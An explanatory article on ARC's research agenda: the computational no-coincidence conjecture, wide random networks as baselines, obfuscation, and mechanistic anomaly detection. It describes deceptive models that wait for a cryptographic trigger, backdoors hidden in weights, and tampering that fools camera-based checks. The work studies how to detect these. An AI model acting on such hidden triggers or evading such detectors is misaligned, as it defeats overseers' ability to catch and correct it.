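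To address this, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes that an algorithm build advice while the network trains. When a training step links the three conditions to one trigger, the advice should record the link. The estimate would then rise to about 10⁻⁷, and training would get a strong signal to remove the trigger. ARC argues that this is possible because training selected the weights, so some process using no more compute than training had the information needed to explain them.

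The advice would have to keep up throughout training, because any kind of correlation it consistently missed is one that training could exploit.

The estimate may not need to be very accurate. The center argues that a harmless model is extremely unlikely to produce something as complicated as a catastrophic plan by chance, whereas a model that is only pretending to be harmless will sometimes choose one by mistake during testing. To tell the two apart, an estimator would still have to find conditions under which the model would deliberately cause harm, but its estimate of their probability could be inaccurate.

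Estimating the probability of a very rare output also requires a distribution of inputs that includes the ones that cause it. A deceptive model might wait to misbehave until it receives the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it predicts somebody will solve one day. If the testers can't produce that solution, even a perfect estimate on their inputs could be too small to distinguish the model from a harmless one. The center hopes to deal with this by giving the estimator whatever information the model has about its future inputs.

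## Correlations without a known cause

In every case so far, somebody could identify the fact that made the presumption of independence fail. For example, one of any two consecutive numbers is even, two gates share an input, and a formula turns each solution of Fermat's equation for cubes into another. If some failures had no such cause, no advice could correct them, and an estimator for neural networks could be badly wrong without anybody being able to trace why. ARC's approach therefore depends on the belief that large departures from the default in mathematics always have a reason.

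### The no-coincidence principle

The mathematician Timothy Gowers stated this belief in an article on why mathematicians trust unproved statements. His no-coincidence principle is that if "an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics", there is a reason for it. For example, if the digits of π behave like random digits, the first million should include about 100,000 threes, give or take 300. A count of 110,000 would be 33 standard deviations too high, so something about π would have to cause the excess. Nobody knows of anything that would, so mathematicians expect a tenth of the digits to be threes.

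The reason doesn't have to be a proof. Mathematicians have a convincing heuristic explanation for the Chebyshev bias in the primes, but the proofs they had in 2025 assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

Gowers's principle also differs from induction. If 11 percent of the first million digits were threes, an inductive reasoner would expect the same of the next million. The principle implies only that the surplus of threes has an explanation, which might or might not apply to later digits.

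### A version about circuits

"Outrageous" and "reason" have no exact definitions. In 2023, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) avoided this problem by asking a precise question about circuits, which Eric Neyman set out in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). The circuits are reversible, meaning that each gate turns different inputs into different outputs, so the whole circuit only shuffles the possible strings of bits. Let C be a reversible circuit that takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits, and let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

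The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there exists an algorithm V, which takes a circuit C and a string of advice π and runs in polynomial time, such that:

- Whenever P(C) is true, V returns 1 for some π whose length is polynomial in the circuit's size.
- Among random reversible circuits, 99 percent have no such π.

Polynomial here means the time or length grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. A single V has to work for every circuit, but each circuit can have its own advice.

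Neyman suggests making a random circuit from n² layers. Each layer divides the 3n wires at random into groups of three and applies to each group one of the 8! = 40,320 reversible gates on three bits. If the circuit used only Toffoli gates, which flip one bit when two others are both 1, it would always turn a string of zeros into itself, so P(C) would never be true and the conjecture would hold trivially.

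The presumption of independence makes P(C) look almost impossible. An input that ends in n zeros has 2n other bits, so there are 2²ⁿ such inputs. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each of them gives an output ending in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If these events are independent, the probability that none of them happens is

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

The events are not quite independent even in a perfect shuffle, because two inputs can't share an output. Allowing for this multiplies the probability by about 0.6, which makes no practical difference to a number this small.

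| n | Estimated probability of P(C) | Number of possible circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^(−445) | 10^(6,400) |
| 20 | 10^(−455,000) | 10^(56,000) |

For n = 10, there are enough circuits that many should satisfy P by chance. This is consistent with the conjecture, because V can test every input when n is small. For n = 20, the estimate implies that no circuit should satisfy P by chance.

But some circuits do have the property. If the first layer flips every bit and the other layers do nothing, an input ending in 20 zeros gives an output ending in 20 ones. The true share of circuits with the property is therefore at least about 10^(−56,000), far more than the estimate. The estimate treated each input as a separate chance of failure, but the same NOT gates act on every input. ARC conjectures that every large circuit with the property has some structure that a short piece of advice can point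 out.

Hilton gives a smaller example of what the principle leaves out. Ten bits can specify 1,024 statements. If each has a 1 percent chance of being true, about ten should be true for no special reason. The principle covers only coincidences too unlikely to be explained by the number of places where one could have occurred.

### Why 99 percent and not 100

If the 99 percent were 100 percent, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has short evidence that a computer can check quickly, and coNP is the class for which every "no" does. For the question of whether P(C) is true, the evidence for a "no" is an input ending in n zeros whose output also ends in n zeros. Most complexity theorists, and ARC's researchers, believe that NP and coNP are different.

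To show how hard a "yes" can be to verify, Neyman starts with any circuit D that takes n bits and returns one. He builds a reversible circuit on three blocks of n bits, x, y and z, which leaves z alone if D(x) = 1 and flips all of z if D(x) = 0. An input with z all zeros keeps those zeros exactly when D(x) = 1. So P holds for the new circuit exactly when D never returns 1. (Neyman's footnote has this the wrong way round, with "satisfiable" for "unsatisfiable".)

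With the 99 percent threshold, V can be much less selective. In a discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC's researchers explain that V could start by accepting any circuit with unusual proportions of different gates, because few random circuits have them. V only has to detect structure that might make P(C) true.

V will have to accept some circuits for which P(C) is false. Suppose a circuit ignores the first n bits and thoroughly scrambles the other 2n. Among inputs ending in n zeros, only the middle n bits affect the ending of the output, so there are 2ⁿ separate chances instead of 2²ⁿ. The estimated probability of P(C) is (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2ⁿ), or about 37 percent. If nobody can tell which of these circuits satisfy P, V has to accept them all, and P(C) will be false for about 63 percent of them.

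ARC had first tried the property that a circuit always outputs 1. But many kinds of deep random circuit nearly always compute a constant, so a circuit having this property would be no coincidence. V could also have checked the property by sampling, without any advice.

### Evidence for and against the conjecture

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof or a refutation, and neither seems likely soon. Neyman thinks that if the conjecture is true, it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, since a proof would have to show that no circuit satisfies P by luck. Refuting it would also be hard. De Bona's *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) points out that a refutation would imply NP ≠ coNP, and therefore P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in computer science.

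A refutation of the conjecture would have to show that bad circuits exist without identifying them. Even an infinite list of strange circuits would not be enough if it came with a proof that they all satisfy P, because the proof could serve as the advice.

De Bona also shows how to reduce V's false acceptances, under an extra assumption. Whether V wrongly accepts a circuit C is a question in NP, so a program can translate it into a new circuit C′, for which P fails exactly when V wrongly accepts C. The improved algorithm accepts C only if V accepts both circuits. If P(C) is true, then so is P(C′), and the right advice still gets C accepted. If V wrongly accepts C, then P(C′) is false, and V may reject C′. De Bona assumes that V catches at least some fixed fraction of its mistakes this way in each round. If that fraction were a half, ten rounds would reduce the false acceptances from 1 percent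 to about 0.001 percent. The running time may grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks, so this doesn't establish the 100 percent version. De Bona leans towards thinking the conjecture is false.

ARC proved a similar principle for a simpler kind of object. Take three groups of 10,000 vertices and connect vertices from different groups at random, each pair with probability 1/100. The graph will have about a million triangles, give or take about 2,000. If a graph of this kind has far more than ten million triangles, an algorithm given suitable advice can detect that it isn't random in less time than it would take to count them. The advice can be a list of weights for the vertices in two of the groups, chosen so that edges join heavily weighted vertices much more often than they would in a random graph. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to longer cycles and to permanents.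 ARC decided that these problems were not rich enough to test the principle and moved on to circuits.

ARC also generated small reversible circuits that satisfy P and found that each had obvious structure that made it satisfy P. This is weak evidence about large circuits, where the structure could be much harder to recognise.

Some critics doubt the principle itself. In the discussion of Neyman's post, one reader argued that most mathematical truths are arbitrary, like the fact that a particular program stops after exactly 100 steps, and that some truths have proofs too long for anyone to write down. ARC's researchers replied that they don't expect a reason for every truth, or a proof for every coincidence. Their reply answers both examples but doesn't show that all the remaining coincidences have short reasons.

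### Random networks as a baseline

ARC wants to explain neural networks, and reversible circuits may differ from them in important ways. A similar conjecture about neural networks requires random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, so that a coincidence would be surprising. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) worked out which activation functions produce this near-independence.

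They follow two inputs through the layers of a very wide network with random weights. At each layer, every neuron receives one number for the first input and one for the second. Let k be the correlation between these two numbers over the random choice of weights. With the weights scaled to keep the variance at 1, the next layer's correlation is

(a₀² + a₁²k + 2a₂²k² + 6a₃²k³ + ...) / (a₀² + a₁² + 2a₂² + 6a₃² + ...),

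where a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on are the coefficients of the activation function's Hermite series. The first of these, a₀, is the function's average over a standard bell curve. If it isn't zero, the formula gives a positive correlation even when k is 0. Every input then produces activations with the same average, and this shared part makes the outputs alike.

ReLU has an average of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Subtracting that number from its output removes the shared part. For two inputs that start with a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives:

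| Layers later | ReLU | ReLU minus 0.399 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

With ordinary ReLU, the correlation approaches 1, so a deep random network gives nearly the same output for every input, up to scale. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that the correlation approaches 0 exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and its average over the bell curve is zero. Tanh also meets both conditions.

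Networks of limited width fit the default less well because the remaining dependence shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, where n is the width, whereas for random reversible circuits it is exponentially small. An estimate like e^(−2ⁿ) for the probability of the coincidence requires the outputs for an exponentially large set of inputs to be mutually independent. Exact pairwise independence would guarantee only that the probability is at most 2⁻ⁿ, and an error of 1/n is too large to establish even this weaker bound.

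The conjecture that Dunbar and Aaronson state for networks also seems to contain a mistake. The network has n inputs, each 1 or −1, and n outputs, and the rare property is that no input makes all the outputs negative. Each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs makes them all negative with probability about 2⁻ⁿ, so about 37 percent of random networks should have the property. V would then have to accept that 37 percent while rejecting 99 percent of random networks. Aaronson's October 2025 talk, *Theory and AI Alignment*, uses 2n input bits, which brings the estimate back to e^(−2ⁿ).

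Aaronson says that he and Dunbar have made it possible to ask ARC's question properly about networks, but have not answered it. He is skeptical of the conjecture and suspects that when a network does have the unlikely property, the reason may by default be "totally inscrutable and obfuscated".

### Logic and statistics

Vaintrob, who spent about three months at ARC in 2024, left doubting the whole idea of a heuristic argument. He thought ARC was forcing together two separate subjects, logic and statistics, because both apply to the same examples. He noted that DNA interests both chemists and information theorists, but that this doesn't mean a single theory unites chemistry and information.

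Divisibility illustrates Vaintrob's point. A quarter of whole numbers are multiples of 4 and a sixth are multiples of 6, so the default estimate for multiples of both is 1/24. The true share is 1/12, because multiples of 4 and of 6 are all even. Among even numbers, half are multiples of 4 and a third are multiples of 6, and multiplying these proportions gives the correct share of even numbers, 1/6. But proving this requires proving that the multiples of both are exactly the multiples of 12, which already gives the answer. Vaintrob saw the statistical step as a useful way to guess, but saw nothing in it to formalize.

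He partly withdrew the criticism in 2025, after Aaronson explained the no-coincidence principle to him. He changed his mind because of the demand for a complete account of why circuits have some property more often than chance predicts. Such an account has to include both proofs and statistical explanations. One circuit may always return 0 because it searches for a counterexample to a true theorem, and explaining this takes a proof. Another may always return 0 because its output depends on only three input bits. There are 2⁸ = 256 functions of three bits, so a random one is always 0 with probability 1/256, and this explanation is statistical. A language for stating reasons would need to express both kinds and combinations of them.

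Vaintrob still expects any ambitious version of the principle to have problems. Some true statements have no proof, and cryptography can hide the reason for a circuit's behavior from anyone who doesn't have a key.

### Programs that hide their structure

Obfuscating a program means rewriting it to hide how it works without changing its outputs. Most cryptographers believe that one form, indistinguishability obfuscation, is possible for any program. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, no one can efficiently determine which of them an obfuscated version came from. Someone might use this to hide why a circuit satisfies P.

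This alone doesn't refute the conjecture, which requires only that good advice exists. The advice could contain the original circuit and the random choices used to obfuscate it. V could then repeat the obfuscation, confirm that it produces the obfuscated circuit, and examine the original. Finding this advice from the obfuscated circuit alone might still be practically impossible. Aaronson's suspicion is a bigger problem for the conjecture because it concerns circuits that nobody obfuscated, which would have no simple original for the advice to describe.

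For neural networks, the obvious danger is a backdoor. Aaronson describes a model that shuts down when it receives the instruction "ROSEBUD456", and this behavior is hidden so well that even the model could not find it by examining its own weights. His example is a safety device, but an attacker could hide a harmful response in the same way. Cryptographers have argued that such backdoors are possible for certain kinds of model, though Aaronson says later work found technical problems in the best-known paper on them.

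ARC plans to record structure during training to avoid this problem. Let x be everything that went into training, and let f(x) be the finished model, which is much smaller. Some questions about the model may be easy to answer from x but hard to answer from f(x). Neyman has asked whether the record can always be a summary of x that is about as long as the model, is quick to compute, and keeps those questions easy to answer.

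Aaronson proposes a possible counterexample based on RSA encryption. Let N be the product of two large primes p and q, let x be a very long number, and let f(x) be the remainder when bˣ is divided by N, for a fixed b. Anyone who knows x can quickly compute the remainder for cˣ, for any other c. A short summary of x, its remainder when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1), would also be enough. For example, if N is 15 and x is 1,000,003, the divisor is 8 and the summary is 3, and 7³ leaves the same remainder when divided by 15 as 7 to the power of 1,000,003. But computing the summary seems to require knowing p and q, and nobody knows a fast way to factor a large N on an ordinary computer. So a short, useful summary can exist even though an algorithm with access to the whole process may be unable to produce it.

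This doesn't show that ordinary training creates such problems. It does show that access to the training process is not automatically enough.

### Whether anyone can find the explanations

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very skeptical that its plans would work. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he points out that some regularities in a neural network have no deeper explanation. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because the two words occur together in its training text. An algorithm looking for explanations has to accept some facts like this without explanation and use its limited capacity to explain others. If it also accepted without explanation that the model behaves well when we ask it to, a deceptive model could go unnoticed.

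Training faces a similar problem in selecting what a model learns, and solves it by keeping whatever reduces the loss. Matolcsi doubts that this solution carries over, because explaining why a model schemes doesn't help predict its performance. The search would need some other criterion for devoting capacity to scheming rather than to countless unimportant details. ARC itself recommended his posts to its readers in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*.

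A researcher who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that ARC had once been willing to treat some logical facts as unexplained, such as a chess queen being worth nine pawns, but now aims to explain everything in a purely computational setting. If losing a queen reduces a chess program's chance of winning by 96.2 percent against a particular opponent, the estimator should be able to deduce that figure more accurately than it could estimate it by playing games. Only facts about the outside world, such as which words follow each other in real text, would come from data.

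ARC's new plan also replaces separate explanations for each question with one body of advice, roughly as large as the model. ARC wants this advice to make the answers to typical questions about the model as easy to estimate as those about a random network. The estimator would deal with unimportant details by computing for longer. A question that takes n bits to specify might need up to n more bits of advice.

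The reply to the objection that the estimator could accept good behavior as a plain fact is that it should prefer simple facts about the data. "Obama follows Barack" is simple to state, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a learning system would have no reason to adopt it as a fact about the world.

These answers make the plan more demanding, but they make failure easier to recognise, since ARC can no longer dismiss a failed explanation inside a computation as an unexplained fact. They don't show that the explanations can be found. ARC said in 2026 that it had yet to fully understand even one non-trivial case of turning structure into advice.

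ARC's best guess is that good advice resembles a compressed description of how the model came about. AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, is an extreme case. The rules, the training algorithm and a random seed determine all its weights, so a short program could in principle reproduce them. But that program would take as long to run as the original training. ARC suggests that the advice might be a series of programs, each longer than the one before but faster to run.

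### Parts that cannot conspire

Dividing a dangerous model into parts too simple to be dangerous, such as single neurons, may not make it safe to analyse, because checking the parts one at a time would miss a deceptive plan that depends on how they interact.

Suppose a model stores a secret decision s, either 0 or 1, in two neurons. The first holds a random bit r, and the second holds r XOR s. Each neuron on its own is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and carries no information about s, but XORing the two recovers s exactly.

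ARC therefore wants parts that are simple and "can't conspire", meaning that they can't coordinate to produce a bad outcome. One way to make this precise is to require the parts to be independent. Neurons aren't independent, since each is correlated with other neurons and with its own behavior on other inputs. Many of ARC's algorithms instead express an estimate as a combination of terms that are uncorrelated as far as the reasoner can tell.

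The no-coincidence principle bears on that last condition. Terms presumed to be unrelated may still be correlated. But if the principle holds, any correlation large enough to matter has a reason, and advice could include that reason.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Correlations that the default fails to predict can also serve as warnings. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to explain why a model's outputs usually agree, and then flag any case in which they agree for a different reason.

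In the example from the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, several cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour. The owner wants to know whether the diamond will really be there. But a thief could tamper with the cameras, and the model would correctly predict that they will show a diamond.

Suppose there are three cameras, and each shows the diamond in 90 percent of the model's predictions on ordinary cases:

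| | All three show it | None shows it | They disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the cameras were independent | 72.9% | 0.1% | 27% |
| What the model predicts | 90% | 10% | 0% |

In ordinary cases, the three predictions agree because the diamond is either there or not. Somewhere inside the model, a single result about the diamond affects all three. Once we account for that result, no correlation is left to explain.

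Now suppose the thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of each camera. The model again predicts three pictures of a diamond, but its internal result about the real diamond has changed. Given that change, the explanation for the ordinary cases implies three pictures of an empty vault. Because that explanation no longer accounts for the agreement, the detector flags the case. Nobody has to supply examples of tampering or identify the part of the model that represents the diamond.

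A test for prime numbers shows that two reasons for the same agreement can be hard to tell apart. If p is prime and doesn't divide a, then aᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. We can treat the test with a = 2, a = 5 and a = 7 as three sensors. For 101, all three give a remainder of 1 because 101 is prime. For 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, all three also give 1, but because 2, 10 and 16, each one less than a prime factor of 561, all divide 560. Every a that shares no factor with 561 gives the same result, so more readings of the same kind would not help, and a detector would have to examine why the tests agree.

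The opposite mistake is to flag harmless cases. A new vault or an unfamiliar kind of burglar could change how the model reaches its prediction even though the diamond is safe. One ARC researcher listed such false alarms among the objections that worried him most in the discussion of Matolcsi's post.

Matolcsi raises a further problem for a system that protects the vault by hiring people or building another AI. It might succeed because its helpers pursue the goals they are given. That explanation would still hold if the helpers made the cameras show a diamond by illegitimate means. ARC concedes in its reply that its methods can't guarantee that every later system an AI builds will behave well.

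ARC originally divided the work into three tasks: formalizing heuristic arguments, finding specific enough explanations of a model's behavior, and checking whether a particular case has the usual explanation. In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, it expected significant progress on the first and third within six months and named the second as the main technical risk. By 2026 the third was also unresolved. ARC acknowledged that nobody had turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and it had mostly set the method aside while it worked on explaining why models perform well at all.

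*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tests simpler detectors that don't depend on explanations, using language models trained to give wrong answers in certain contexts. The detectors flag internal activity that differs substantially from the activity in trusted examples. Some separated normal from anomalous cases very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks.
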